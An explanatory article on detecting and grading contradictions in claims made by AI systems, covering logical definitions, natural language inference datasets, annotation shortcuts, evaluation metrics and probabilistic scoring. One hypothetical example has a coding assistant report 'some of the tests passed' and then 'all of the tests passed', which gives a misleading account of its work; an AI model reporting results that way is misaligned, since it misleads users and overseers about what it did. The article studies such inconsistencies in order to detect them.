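# Detecting and grading conflict between the claims AI systems make in natural language

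## What it means for two claims to conflict, and what a grade might measure

Contradiction detection is the task of finding statements that cannot all be true together. Computational linguists have been building programs to do this in ordinary text since the 2000s. A single large language model makes many claims in conversations, reports and notes that it stores for later, and some of them conflict with others. The people who oversee these models want to find these conflicts automatically. They also want to grade them, because a slip over a date deserves less attention than a reversal about a patient's allergy. Researchers disagree about what it means for two claims to conflict, and so about what a grade should measure.

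Suppose an AI assistant that keeps notes on patients records in March that Alice's medication is penicillin, and in April that it is amoxicillin. The pair comes from *TOKI* (2026), a proposal for handling contradictions in the stored memory of AI agents. *TOKI* defines two facts as contradictory when they have the same subject and predicate but different objects, and their periods of validity share at least one instant. Alice's two entries meet the definition because the March entry has no end date and so still holds in April. If her doctor had switched her to amoxicillin and the assistant had closed the March entry, there would be no conflict. There would also be no conflict if Alice takes both drugs, but the entries would still meet the definition, because it doesn't allow for a patient having more than one medication at a time.

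Reference matters as much as time, because two claims about Alice may be about different people with that name. Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, discuss a pair of sentences, one about a race car starting up in front of a crowd and the other about a man driving down a lonely road. All five annotators called this a contradiction because the convention in such datasets is to assume that both sentences describe the same scene. Without that assumption, the sentences are about different roads and are unrelated. Verbs raise the same difficulty. *Survey of NLU Benchmarks Diagnosing Linguistic Phenomena* (2025) notes that "John likes Gary" contradicts "John dislikes Gary" because both describe a present state, but two sentences about an act of giving may contradict each other only if they describe the same act, rather than two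 gifts in quick succession.

Two statements can also appear to conflict because they leave out the conditions under which they hold. *Detecting Contradictory Evidence on Drug-Disease Associations at Scale* (Lan, Menke and colleagues, 2026) collects 542 pairs of contradictory claims from reports of drug trials, each pair about the same drug and disease. The trials had studied different populations in 51.3% of the pairs, used different doses or lengths of treatment in 35.6%, and measured different outcomes in 64.0%. Many of these contradictions would presumably disappear if every conclusion stated its conditions. Hedging can also remove a contradiction, since "Alice may be taking amoxicillin" is consistent with the March entry. Conflict is therefore a relation between claims, not bare sentences, where a claim is a statement taken with the context that fixes its time, subject and conditions.

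### Contradictories, contraries and unlikely pairs

Logicians divide outright conflict into two kinds. Two claims are contradictories if exactly one of them must be true, like "She is sitting" and "She is not sitting". They are contraries if they cannot both be true but can both be false. For example, a dog cannot be both all black and all white, but it may be neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contradiction* (2006) explains that Aristotle's law of non-contradiction rules out both kinds of pair, but only for the same thing at the same time and in the same respect. That qualification already covers most of what can go wrong with Alice's notes.

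If two claims in a model's output are contradictory, exactly one is wrong, and checking either settles both. If they are contraries, both may be wrong, as they would be if Alice were on neither drug.

For real claims, contraries are easier to produce than contradictories. Catalán Gris and Gerdes, in *On the difficulty of producing good linguistic lies*, needed false counterparts for 235 true statements from articles on syntax, and many of the counterparts they used were contraries. One true statement is that all intransitive verbs in Warlpiri, an Australian language, combine with a subject in the absolutive case. Its counterpart puts the subject in the ergative case. Both statements would be false if some of these verbs took one case and some took the other. Words like "usually" leave more room for both statements to be false. One statement is that Basque verbs of a certain class "usually"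 take an ergative subject, and the proposed counterpart is that none do. If a third of them did, both statements would be false. For some hedged claims, it is hard to find any counterpart. When the pair asked the language model GPT-5.2 about a false statement that certain constructions "appear related on a superficial level", it replied that such an unspecific statement is hard to falsify.

Some claims fit neither of these two kinds but are unlikely to be true together. Suppose the notes state that Alice is allergic to penicillin (A) and that her doctor prescribed it (B). Doctors make mistakes, so both can be true, but learning either makes the other less probable: P(B | A) < P(B), and likewise P(A | B) < P(A). "Tension" is a convenient word for this wider relation, with contradiction as its extreme. The boundary between contradiction and weaker tension is partly a matter of convention. Chen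 and colleagues told their annotators to mark a contradiction when a claim was "unlikely to be true given the evidence", which includes pairs that a logician would not call contradictory.

When a word is vague, people can use a sentence with the exact form of a contradiction to describe a borderline case. In one experiment that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, most participants accepted that a man just under six feet was "tall and not tall", but rejected "tall" and "not tall" when each was taken alone.

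### What a sentence entails and what it merely suggests

Under the definition in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), a set of sentences entails another sentence when that sentence is true in every possible world where all the sentences in the set are true. Two claims then contradict each other when one entails that the other is false. But people often convey more than their sentences entail, and the philosopher H. P. Grice called this extra content implicature. Someone who says that some athletes smoke will normally be taken to mean that not all of them do, yet the speaker can add "indeed, all do" without self-contradiction. The usual way to tell implicature from entailment is to check whether the speaker can deny the extra content like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* calls this test cancelability, and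 philosophers have found exceptions to it.

Suppose a coding assistant reports "Some of the tests passed" and, a minute later about the same run, "All of the tests passed". Neither report entails that the other is false, but the first gave the user the wrong impression that not all of the tests had passed. A detector should flag the pair if it is meant to catch misleading statements, but need not if it is meant to catch only false ones. Similarly, someone who answers a party invitation with "I have to work" misleads the host without lying if they do have to work but are going to the party anyway.

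Designers of language tests have not settled this question either. *Stress-Testing* notes that computational linguists may count "some students did not pass" as following from "some students managed to pass", though logically it does not. Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues (2025), in *Entailed Between the Lines*, would count both implied and explicit entailments but label them separately. They built a dataset to teach models to recognise implied entailments and distinguish them from explicit ones. A detector trained to count implied entailments will disagree with one trained to count only explicit ones, even if both work as intended.

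### A strict definition, and what falls outside it

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, use one of the strictest definitions of contradiction in current work. They study faults in AI models' answers to questions about images, and they use an LLM judge, a language model instructed to label text, to find contradictions and other faults. To label a contradiction, the judge must identify two specific passages in the final answer that cannot both be true. Both must concern the same object, quantity or conclusion, under the same conditions, at the same time and measured in the same way. The judge must not count a contradiction if the answer withdraws one of the passages or offers it only as an alternative.

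One answer meets the definition because it lists a white-haired person with glasses as item 4 and then concludes that the person is the fifth from the left. An answer that dates a bronze to "possibly late Shang" but allows that it could be early Western Zhou does not meet the definition, because the date is hedged. An answer that places an object on the viewer's left and on the object's own right does not meet it either, because it distinguishes the two viewpoints. The definition does not depend on whether the claims are correct, so a model that miscounts the apples in a picture and sticks to its count has made an error but has not contradicted itself.

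This is a sensible rule for a judge whose verdicts must be justified, but it excludes claims that are only unlikely to be true together, and clashes between what one sentence states and what another suggests. It also requires two passages, so it excludes conflicts that need three. For example, any two of the claims "The meeting is on Monday or Tuesday", "It is not on Monday" and "It is not on Tuesday" can be true together, but all three cannot. And because the judge reads one answer at a time, it can't detect when a model tells one user the opposite of what it told another.

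### Four things a graded score might measure

A number between 0 and 1 beside a pair of claims looks precise, but it may stand for any of the following:

- how improbable it is that the claims are true together;
- what share of readers see a conflict;
- how serious the conflict is;
- how confident the detector is that it has found one.

Alice's medication shows how much these measures can differ. Amoxicillin belongs to the penicillin family, so "penicillin" in the March entry may be a loose name for the same drug. A pharmacist would think it quite likely that both entries are true, which puts the improbability at perhaps 0.2. Most lay readers see two different drugs, and perhaps 80 in 100 would report a conflict. The seriousness is low, because a patient who is allergic to one of the drugs should normally avoid the other too, so the warning on her file stays the same. A program that compares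 the two entries finds different words in a slot that takes one value, and returns 0.99. These figures are invented but plausible. If the entries are instead "Alice tolerates penicillin" and "Alice may have reacted badly to penicillin as a child", the order nearly reverses. The hedge would keep many readers from calling this a contradiction, and Wang and colleagues' judge would have to mark it 0, but a doctor would want to see it before anything else in the file.

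Improbability and the share of readers are the easiest to confuse, since both often come from the same data. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) separates two ways a split vote among annotators can arise. Sometimes every annotator is unsure in the same way, and the split reflects a shared probability. At other times each annotator is certain but has assumed a different context, so a 60–40 split doesn't reflect any annotator's degree of belief. Averaging probabilities that people give directly creates the same problem, because an average of 0.5 may come from general doubt or from two confident groups that disagree. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) criticizes UNLI, a dataset of such probability judgments, for this reason. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) collected labels and confidence ratings from the same people and found some connection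 between confidence and agreement. Confidence averaged about 5.4 on a six-point scale where all five annotators agreed and was lower where they were divided. The study still treats confidence and disagreement as complementary signals and doesn't use either as a substitute for the other.

Grading conflicts by seriousness is also difficult. *RefusalBench* (2025) tests whether models decline to answer from faulty source material, and it grades the contradictions planted in that material by intensity. Opposite statements about whether a toy is safe for children under three count as medium, while a switch described as simultaneously on and off, or two revenue figures that differ by a factor of ten, count as high. The scale evidently measures how obvious the contradiction is rather than how much harm would result from believing the false claim.

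*Arbiter* (Mason, 2026), which studies conflicting instructions to coding agents, deliberately uses two separate scales. One rates a finding's impact, from "minor" to "critical". The other rates how sure the examining model is that something is wrong, from "curious" to "alarming". Mason calls the scales orthogonal, so a finding can be both "curious" and "critical". Separating them is a good idea, but they overlap in practice because "alarming" is defined as a fault structurally guaranteed to cause failures, which is very nearly the definition of "critical".

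### How researchers score a detector

Researchers test the grade against human labels, whatever it stands for, often with the measures below. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that really are contradictions. Recall is the share of real contradictions that the detector flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P + R), and is low whenever either is low. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen contradiction gets a higher score than a randomly chosen pair without one, so random guessing scores 50%.

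Different measures can give very different impressions of the same detector. Chen and colleagues tried one on 1,143 pairs, of which 66 were contradictions. Its recall was 92% and its AUROC 91%, but its precision was only 16%. It caught about 61 of the 66 contradictions and raised about 326 false alarms, for an F1 of about 27%. The false-flag rate, the share of conflict-free pairs that the detector wrongly reports, works out to about 30%. The pairs were hard because the researchers drew them from cases where an earlier model had claimed to find a relation between a statement and a probably irrelevant page. But wherever contradictions are rare, a detector can rank pairs well and still be wrong about most of the pairs it flags.

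Strictness does not guarantee a good score either. Wang and colleagues compared several LLM judges with human labels on 2,500 answers. The judges' F1 was between 56.1% and 62.5% for detecting contradiction, but more than 90% for detecting private reasoning that had leaked into an answer. Earlier judges had disagreed on about three in ten of the 2,500 answers, which will have lowered these scores.

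Grades need other measures, such as Cohen's kappa and rank correlation. Cohen's kappa measures how far two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce. It is observed agreement minus expected agreement, divided by one minus expected agreement. Rank correlation, either Spearman's or Kendall's, measures how closely two sets of scores put the same items in the same order, on a scale from −1 to 1. *When Reviews Disagree* (Kumar, Kamdar and colleagues, 2026) used both on disagreements between scientific reviewers, such as one who finds nothing new in a paper and another who finds it "somewhat novel". Experts graded each conflict from 1 to 3. The paper's best system, in which language models argue over the grade before another model decides, reached a kappa of 0.39 and a Spearman correlation of 0.62. Kappa treats a 2 in place of a 3 as a complete miss, while rank correlation depends mostly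 on whether the milder conflicts are graded below the sharper ones. Both figures cover only conflicts that the system and the experts both found, so they leave out any the system missed.

All these measures need somebody to supply the right labels. Overseers are interested in conflict largely because they can use a working detector where nobody has the right answers. *Time as Structure* (2026) reports a test that asked models about the order of 190 pairs of legal events, with each question put in both directions, only one of which can be true. Two models answering directly gave the same answer in both directions on 32% and 52% of the pairs. A reader who doesn't know the case can tell that one answer in each such pair is wrong, but not which one. Researchers call tests of this kind consistency checks, and they can also use rules that don't concern time. For example, if one sentence contradicts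 another, the second should also contradict the first, but in a small experiment in *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025), roughly one in ten of the models' contradiction verdicts changed when the two sentences were swapped. Ordinary accuracy scores partly hide such failures, because a model that answers "yes" to both possible orders of two events scores 50% on that pair without showing any grasp of the order.

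## The view that conflict is a category with a right answer

Testing a detector requires right answers, and the simplest account of conflict provides them by placing each pair of claims in one of a few categories, including contradiction. Most work on contradiction detection rests on this account, which has several advantages. Annotators can learn the categories from a page of instructions, and programs can learn them from the annotators' labels. Anyone can compare two programs by scoring them on the same pairs, even years apart. And somebody deciding whether to ring Alice's doctor ultimately needs a yes or a no, even if the detector also gives a number.

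This is useful only if people agree on the labels, and for contradiction they mostly do. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) collected five labels (each entailment, contradiction or neutral, meaning neither) for each of about 57,000 pairs. Agreement, measured with Fleiss's kappa, which is like Cohen's kappa but allows more than two labellers, was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. *Finding Contradictions in Text* (de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning, 2008) marked the contradictions among 800 pairs that a US standards agency had also labelled, and the two sets of labels had a kappa of 0.81. Someone who believes in fixed labels can treat the remaining disagreement as noise and settle it by majority vote.

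### From two labels to three

The task took its modern form in 2005, when PASCAL, a European research network, ran a competition in recognising textual entailment. Dagan, Glickman and Magnini describe the competition in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005). Each program had to label 800 pairs of short texts true or false, according to whether people would typically infer one text (the hypothesis) from the other (now usually called the premise). Very probable inferences counted as true. For example, one premise mentions a shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the official answer is that he died in 1993, although he could in theory have died of his wounds a year later.

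The organisers got their right answers partly by discarding disputed pairs. They removed about a fifth of the pairs because two judges disagreed on them, and a further 13% because they looked controversial. Outside groups who relabelled parts of the remaining set agreed with the official answers 91% to 96% of the time. Most of the programs scored between 50% and 60%, and guessing would score 50%. Some of the best results came from programs that did little more than compare words, though five others used logical provers.

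This competition had no separate label for contradiction. A hypothesis was marked "false" whether the premise ruled it out or merely failed to support it. De Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning later marked the contradictions in the data from the first three competitions. They rejected the strict logical definition as too narrow to be useful, and counted two sentences as contradictory if they were extremely unlikely to be true together. By this definition, "Sally sold a boat to John" contradicts "John sold a boat to Sally", although each could have sold the other a boat. They also counted conflicting reports as contradictions. In one example, eyewitnesses said that a man had jumped over a station turnstile, while leaked documents suggested that he had walked in casually. Both sources may be reported accurately, but their accounts of how the man entered the station can't both be true.

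They sorted contradictions by what produces them. The table gives each kind's share of the 80 contradictions in one PASCAL set and of 131 they collected from news, Wikipedia and other real texts. The last column gives the number their program caught in a separate test.

| Source of the contradiction | Example | PASCAL set | Real texts | Caught in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | Capital punishment is a catalyst for crime / a deterrent to crime | 15.0% | 9.2% | 3 of 7 |
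| Negation | Juries and not judges must impose death sentences / only judges can | 8.8% | 17.6% | 3 of 5 |
| Number or date | An explosion killed more than 50 / 28 confirmed dead thus far | 8.8% | 29.0% | 2 of 7 |
| Factive or modal word | The bombers had not managed to enter / the bombers entered | 5.0% | 6.9% | 1 of 10 |
| Sentence structure | Santer succeeded Delors / Delors succeeded Santer | 16.3% | 3.1% | 4 of 19 |
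| Other wording | A commission said she did nothing wrong / it accuses her | 18.8% | 21.4% | 0 of 12 |
| World knowledge | Microsoft's Israeli branch dates from 1989 / Microsoft dates from 1989 | 27.5% | 13.0% | 1 of 12 |

A program can often spot antonyms, negations and mismatched numbers without understanding the whole sentence. Contradictions of these kinds make up a third of those in the PASCAL set but over half of those in real texts, where death tolls rise and newspapers update their figures. The example with numbers shows how loose the definition is, because more than 50 people may well have died if 28 deaths are confirmed "thus far".

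The program parsed both sentences into graphs of grammatical relations, matched their words and looked for mismatches. It caught 14 of the 72 contradictions in the test, and its reported precision implies 47 false alarms. Most of the false alarms came from differences in sentence structure. Numbers also caused errors, as when the program treated a 32% rise in Nike's profit as contradicting a 12% rise in its American orders. De Marneffe and colleagues concluded that a detector must first establish that two sentences describe the same event. President Kennedy's murder can't have happened in both Texas and Washington, but two reports of attacks on convoys in Iraq probably describe two attacks.

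### One event, by assumption

A few hundred contradictions were too few to train a program on, so Bowman and colleagues paid people to write more. About 2,500 online workers read captions of photographs without seeing the photographs. For each caption, they wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The resulting Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) has 570,000 pairs, divided almost equally among entailment, neutral and contradiction.

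The earlier pair about a race car and a lonely road comes from SNLI, which used photographs to settle whether two sentences describe the same event. Bowman and colleagues illustrate the problem with "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean", which contradict each other only if they describe the same sinking. If annotators never assume a shared event, almost the only contradictions left involve sweeping statements, like "No boat has ever sunk in the Atlantic". But if they always assume one, they have to say that "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" contradicts "I had a sandwich for lunch today", since a single event can't be both. The assumption is natural for two captions of one photo because they describe the same scene.

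The label is therefore correct for captions of one photo, and a classifier trained on SNLI implicitly learns to assume that two sentences describe the same scene. This assumption can cause errors when the classifier compares two notes in an AI assistant's memory, which may be about different boats.

Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, tried the same method without photographs. Their corpus, MultiNLI, has 433,000 pairs from ten kinds of English, including telephone calls, government documents, travel guides and fiction. They expected the question of whether two sentences describe the same event to spoil agreement on such abstract material, and were surprised when it didn't. All five labels matched on 58.2% of the pairs they checked, against 58.3% for SNLI. This is good evidence that fixed labels can work outside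 photo captions. But the researchers reached this level by testing prompts and discussing them with the annotators, so the agreement partly reflects how well the annotators learned the researchers' conventions.

### How a classifier reaches its answer

One example in the instructions to SNLI's workers has the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and the hypothesis "The pets are sitting on a couch". The simplest neural network that Williams and colleagues trained would process this pair as follows.

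1. It looks up a vector, here a list of 300 numbers, for every word. Words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors.
2. It adds up the vectors of the words in the premise to get one vector *p*, and does the same for the hypothesis to get *h*.
3. It joins *p*, *h*, their difference and their element-by-element product into one list of 1,200 numbers. The difference and the product make it easier to pick up where the sentences match and where they part.
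4. It multiplies this list by weights learned in training, and after one intermediate layer it arrives at three scores, one for each label.
5. It turns the scores into probabilities with a function called the softmax.

The softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so P(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where zᵢ is the score for label i. Suppose the scores are −1.0 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 2.0 for contradiction. The exponentials are about 0.37, 1.65 and 7.39. Dividing each by their sum, 9.41, gives probabilities of about 0.04, 0.18 and 0.79, which add up to 1.01 only because of rounding. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores. Contradiction scores 1.5 higher than neutral, so it is e^1.5, or about 4.5, times as probable.

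During training, the program compares these probabilities with the human label. The usual penalty is −ln 0.79, or about 0.24, if the label is contradiction, and −ln 0.18, or about 1.7, if it is neutral. The program then adjusts its weights slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over hundreds of thousands of pairs.

The 0.79 is thus an estimate of the probability that annotators chose "contradiction". On the fixed-label view, it is only the detector's confidence, and many programs discard it and report only the most probable label.

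Adding up word vectors discards word order. "Santer succeeded Delors" and "Delors succeeded Santer" get the same vector, so this classifier cannot tell that kind of contradiction from a repetition. It still scored 80.6% on SNLI, which should have made people suspicious of the test, and 64.8% on MultiNLI genres it had seen in training. Later classifiers are mostly transformers, which typically read both sentences as one sequence and keep track of word order.

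### Shortcuts to the right label

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, gave a simple text classifier only the hypotheses, without the premises. It still chose the right label for 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI, where always choosing the most common label scores about 35%. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) reports that classifiers given only the hypotheses also beat the most-common-label baseline on six of the ten datasets it examines.

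Because the workers wrote quickly, their word choices gave away the answers. To write a false caption, they added "nobody" or "no", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. "Cat" also indicated contradiction, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. To write a true caption, they often replaced a specific word with a general one. "Animals" and "outdoors" became two of the telltale words for entailment, and both appear in the example in the workers' instructions.

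Gururangan and colleagues then split the test pairs into easy ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best full model they tried scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, with 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MultiNLI, it scored 87.6% on the easy pairs and 64.1% on the hard ones.

These findings don't rule out fixed labels because, as Gururangan and colleagues point out, a telltale word doesn't make any label wrong. A sleeping man isn't inspecting a uniform. The mistakes were in the choice of pairs and in the belief that a high score meant understanding. The choice is awkward to repair, though. If researchers delete every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a sign of the other two labels. Replacing the workers with language models doesn't solve the problem either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited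 Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar giveaways in the models' pairs. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses also did much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, so the models may share habits.

Another shortcut is to check whether the two sentences share words. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from the premise, against 0.2% of the others, so a classifier can learn that shared words mean entailment. It will then accept "Delors succeeded Santer" as following from "Santer succeeded Delors". *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) introduced HANS, a dataset of pairs in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, so overlap doesn't predict the label. *Lost in Inference* (2024), by Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, recounts that classifiers built on BERT, a language model from 2018, did poorly on HANS compared with earlier datasets.

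The dataset ANLI (Adversarial NLI, 2020) was built to address such weaknesses. People wrote examples to make the best current models fail, over several rounds against increasingly strong models. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) reports that classifiers given only the hypothesis did no better than chance on ANLI. These classifiers were trained on small datasets, so the result is weak evidence that the giveaways were gone.

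### Where large models stand

Developers of large language models rarely report NLI scores, so Madaan and colleagues tested whether older NLI benchmarks could still distinguish between models. They ran six Llama and Mistral models on five benchmarks. With no worked examples in the prompt, the models did poorly on all but one benchmark. Adding one example helped a great deal, but going beyond three or four helped little. With examples, larger models beat smaller ones on almost every benchmark. The best reached 80% to 90% on some benchmarks, but none passed 70% on the hardest part of ANLI. Madaan and colleagues also found no sign that seeing the test pairs in training had raised the models' scores.

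Madaan and colleagues read 40 answers that the largest Llama model got wrong on MultiNLI and found some ambiguity in every one. In one case, 31 of the 100 people who labelled the pair agreed with the model. In another, most of the 100 agreed with the model, which was wrong only by the official label. Once a model performs this well, a higher score may only mean that it is better at guessing which reading the original annotators chose.

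Newer models do well on the clearer pairs. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2026) tested 13 models on MultiNLI pairs for which at least 80 of 100 annotators had chosen the same label. The smallest model scored 59%, but the eight strongest all scored between 89% and 95%. Gemma-4-31B, a model that anyone can download, had the top score of 94.5%, and OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol scored 92.4%. The percentages are consistent with a test of 289 pairs, so the difference between these two models would be six pairs. A test like this can still show that a model is too weak to use as a detector, but it can't rank the strong ones.

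Overall scores hide weaknesses that appear on harder material. In *Negation*, Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues (2025) took hypotheses in four languages and added a version of each with the main verb negated, such as "There isn't anyone jumping" for "There is someone jumping". If one version follows from the premise, the other should contradict it, so a model that understands negation should do equally well on both. Larger models generally came closer to this, whereas earlier research had found that size made almost no difference. They did well with long, factual premises from Wikipedia, but even large models had trouble with SNLI's short captions. Some of that trouble may come from the labels, since a caption doesn't establish that "A man is outside" and "A man isn't outside" are about the same man.

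Mathematics ought to suit fixed labels better than any other subject. *Math Natural Language Inference* tested ten models from 2023 and 2024 on 279 pairs based on sentences from papers on category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. Accuracy ranged from 71% to 91%. Most of the models caught over 90% of the contradictions, but they also labeled neutral pairs as contradictions. GPT-4 caught 99% of the contradictions and mislabeled 20% of the neutral pairs this way, while Llama 3 mislabeled 35%. A typical mistake was to ignore a condition. One premise states that an object is known to have a certain property "in the nilpotent case", and the hypothesis states that it is not known to have the property. The models labeled this pair a contradiction, although the hypothesis may concern the general case.

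Other disputes over the mathematical pairs do not look like mistakes. The mathematicians held that working through "numerous examples" entails working through two, and the models disagreed. The mathematicians are right about what the sentence entails, but a reader of "two examples" will normally take it to mean only two. Newer models would presumably avoid the error about the nilpotent case, but more capability won't settle what "two" should mean, because that depends on whether the label covers implicature.

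The best results come from engineering. In *Natural Language Inference for Consistency Checking in Requirements Engineering*, Volkenandt and Rumpe had GPT-4o write contradictions and paraphrases of about 2,400 German requirements for car components, which gave them over 21,000 pairs. GPT-4o then labelled 97.4% of the test pairs correctly, with an F1 of 96.8% on contradictions. The better of two smaller classifiers, trained on MultiNLI and a multilingual counterpart, labelled 84.0% correctly, with an F1 of 79.2% on contradictions. Every model made 40% to 75% more errors on pairs that had gone through more paraphrasing.

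These scores probably overstate the models' ability. GPT-4o wrote the contradictions that it later had to find. The neutral pairs consist of unrelated requirements, but the hard cases for an engineer are requirements about the same part that look incompatible and aren't. Volkenandt and Rumpe estimate from a manual check that only 1.4% of the contradiction labels are wrong, but even their example is debatable. It pairs a requirement that a part "must be designed for a minimum oil temperature" of −35 °C with one that says −25 °C. The two conflict if the temperature is the exact lower limit of the design, but if it is the cold that the part must survive, a part built for −35 °C meets both.

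### Explaining a contradiction away

That defence of the oil temperatures is an example of what Chan and colleagues call a reconciliatory explanation. Their example is "Cassie hates coffee" and "She buys coffee everyday", which can both be true if she buys it for her colleagues. They asked 13 models to invent such explanations for 275 pairs from MultiNLI. For each pair, "contradiction" was the most common choice among 100 annotators but never unanimous, and on average 62 chose it. In one pair, the premise is that the National Football League semifinals "are set" and the hypothesis is that "they" could not disclose when the dates would be set. Seventy annotators saw a contradiction, but the organisers may have fixed the dates and promised to keep them secret for now.

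Gemma-4-31B judged the explanations using only the ordinary NLI labels. To succeed, an explanation must not contradict the premise, and adding it to the premise must change the verdict from contradiction to entailment. Without the first condition, a model could pass by repeating the hypothesis.

Chan and colleagues scored the models on the 195 of 275 pairs in which the judge initially saw a contradiction. The best, gpt-5.6-sol, succeeded on 62.6%. Gemma-4-31B reached 47.2%, even though it was judging its own work and had beaten gpt-5.6-sol at labelling. Most explanations were consistent with the premise, and those that failed usually did so because the hypothesis still didn't follow. Longer reasoning was associated with worse results. An output twice as long had 44% lower odds of success, after controlling for the model and for how many annotators had seen a contradiction. The success rates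 are rough, because two of the researchers checked 104 explanations and agreed only moderately with each other (a kappa of 0.43) and slightly less with the judge.

Chan and colleagues chose disputed pairs, so their results don't show that most contradictions could be explained away with enough thought. If two claims strictly cannot both be true, no further fact will reconcile them, and an explanation can only show that a reader had misunderstood one of them. The pairs that can be reconciled are mainly those that meet only the looser definition of contradiction, under which two claims need only be very unlikely to be true together. A correct label for such a pair can become wrong when one more sentence is added. The experiment doesn't refute fixed labels, which it uses to measure success, but it ties each label to the information available at the time.

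It also found that for every ten more annotators out of 100 who had called a pair a contradiction, the odds that a model could explain the conflict away fell by about 13%. A pair with 45 votes and a pair with 95 can carry the same label in the dataset, even though the conflict in the first is easier to explain away.

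## The view that conflict is a degree of improbability

Fixed labels already depend on probability. PASCAL's organisers accepted very probable inferences, and de Marneffe and colleagues counted two sentences as contradictory if they were very unlikely to both be true, so both groups needed a probability cut-off. Researchers who treat conflict as a degree of improbability would report the probability itself and leave the cut-off to whoever uses the score. Their main argument is that most everyday inferences are only more or less likely, so any small set of labels will group very different cases together.

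*Uncertain Natural Language Inference* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a caption from SNLI about a man singing into a microphone. SNLI labels five hypotheses about him neutral, but people put the chance that he is performing on stage at 84%, that he is performing in a bar at 14%, and that he is singing the national anthem at a crowded stadium at 0.6%.

### Collecting probabilities and predicting them

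To collect such figures, Chen and colleagues recruited online workers and kept the 40 who passed a test. One question asked for the chance that a tossed coin comes up heads, and any answer between 0.375 and 0.625 was accepted. Each worker then saw five pairs of sentences at a time and set a slider for each, adjusting the settings relative to one another. The slider had 10,000 steps, and a logistic curve converted its position into a probability. The curve made the steps very small near 0 and 1, so workers could distinguish a small chance from a much smaller one. Two workers judged each pair, and a third also judged it if their settings were more than 2,000 steps apart. The pair's score was the average of their answers.

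This produced scores for 61,597 SNLI pairs. The average was 0.93 for entailment, 0.43 for neutral and 0.02 for contradiction, so the averages follow the expected order of the labels. But scores varied widely within each label. One pair labeled a contradiction describes a wrestler in blue celebrating and claims the wrestler is undefeated, which people gave a 50% chance. Another describes a race car sitting in the pits and claims it is going fast, which scored about one in 3.5 million. Nobody can judge such odds by eye, and the exact figure probably reflects the slider's curve more than anyone's opinion, but the two pairs clearly don't belong in the same category.

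The researchers then trained BERT to predict the scores. Its final layer produces a single number *z* instead of one number for each label. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), converts *z* into a probability, so 0 becomes 0.5 and −4 becomes about 0.02. The training penalty is smallest when this probability equals the human average.

The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the human scores. This rose to 0.67 when the model first trained on the rest of SNLI, with each label replaced by its average score. Training on only those roughly 500,000 converted labels gave 0.52, so about 55,000 graded pairs were more useful than over nine times as many labelled ones, at least for predicting grades. The old shortcuts still worked, since a model given only the hypotheses reached 0.42. The full model also made some bad mistakes, such as giving the race car in the pits a 72% chance of going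 fast, apparently because race cars usually do.

To measure how well people do, Chen and colleagues had the same workers judge pairs they had not seen before. The new averages had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the original ones. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Always Tell Me The Odds*, later reached 0.81 with a 14-billion-parameter model. They divided the range from 0 to 1 into bins, trained the model to predict how likely each bin was, and took the weighted average. GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model, which had no such training, reached 0.70 at best. Both the human score and the trained model's score measure agreement with the averages of two or three workers, and a model trained on tens of thousands of judgments from the same 40 people can learn their habits, so its higher score doesn't mean that it estimates the true probabilities better than people do.

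### From improbability to conflict

These scores estimate P(B | A), the probability of the hypothesis B given the premise A. There is tension only if P(B | A) is lower than P(B), so a low score alone does not mean that A and B conflict. The hypothesis that a man is singing the national anthem at a stadium scored 0.6% because it is so specific, but learning that he is singing into a microphone makes it more likely.

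Take again the claims that Alice is allergic to penicillin (A) and that her doctor prescribed it (B). Suppose a system gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.8, but gives B only 0.1 on the assumption that A is true. Accepting A makes B eight times less likely, so there is strong tension between the claims. The three figures also can't all be right. Multiplying gives the probability that both claims are true:

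P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A) = 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

The first two figures require a much higher value. A is false with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.2, so the probability that at least one of them is false is at most 0.3. Both must therefore be true with probability at least 0.7:

P(A and B) ≥ P(A) + P(B) − 1 = 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7

The shortfall is 0.7 − 0.09 = 0.61. To remove it, the system has to change at least one figure. If it keeps 0.9 and 0.1, for example, it can give B at most 0.19, which is the 0.09 from above plus the 0.1 chance that Alice has no allergy.

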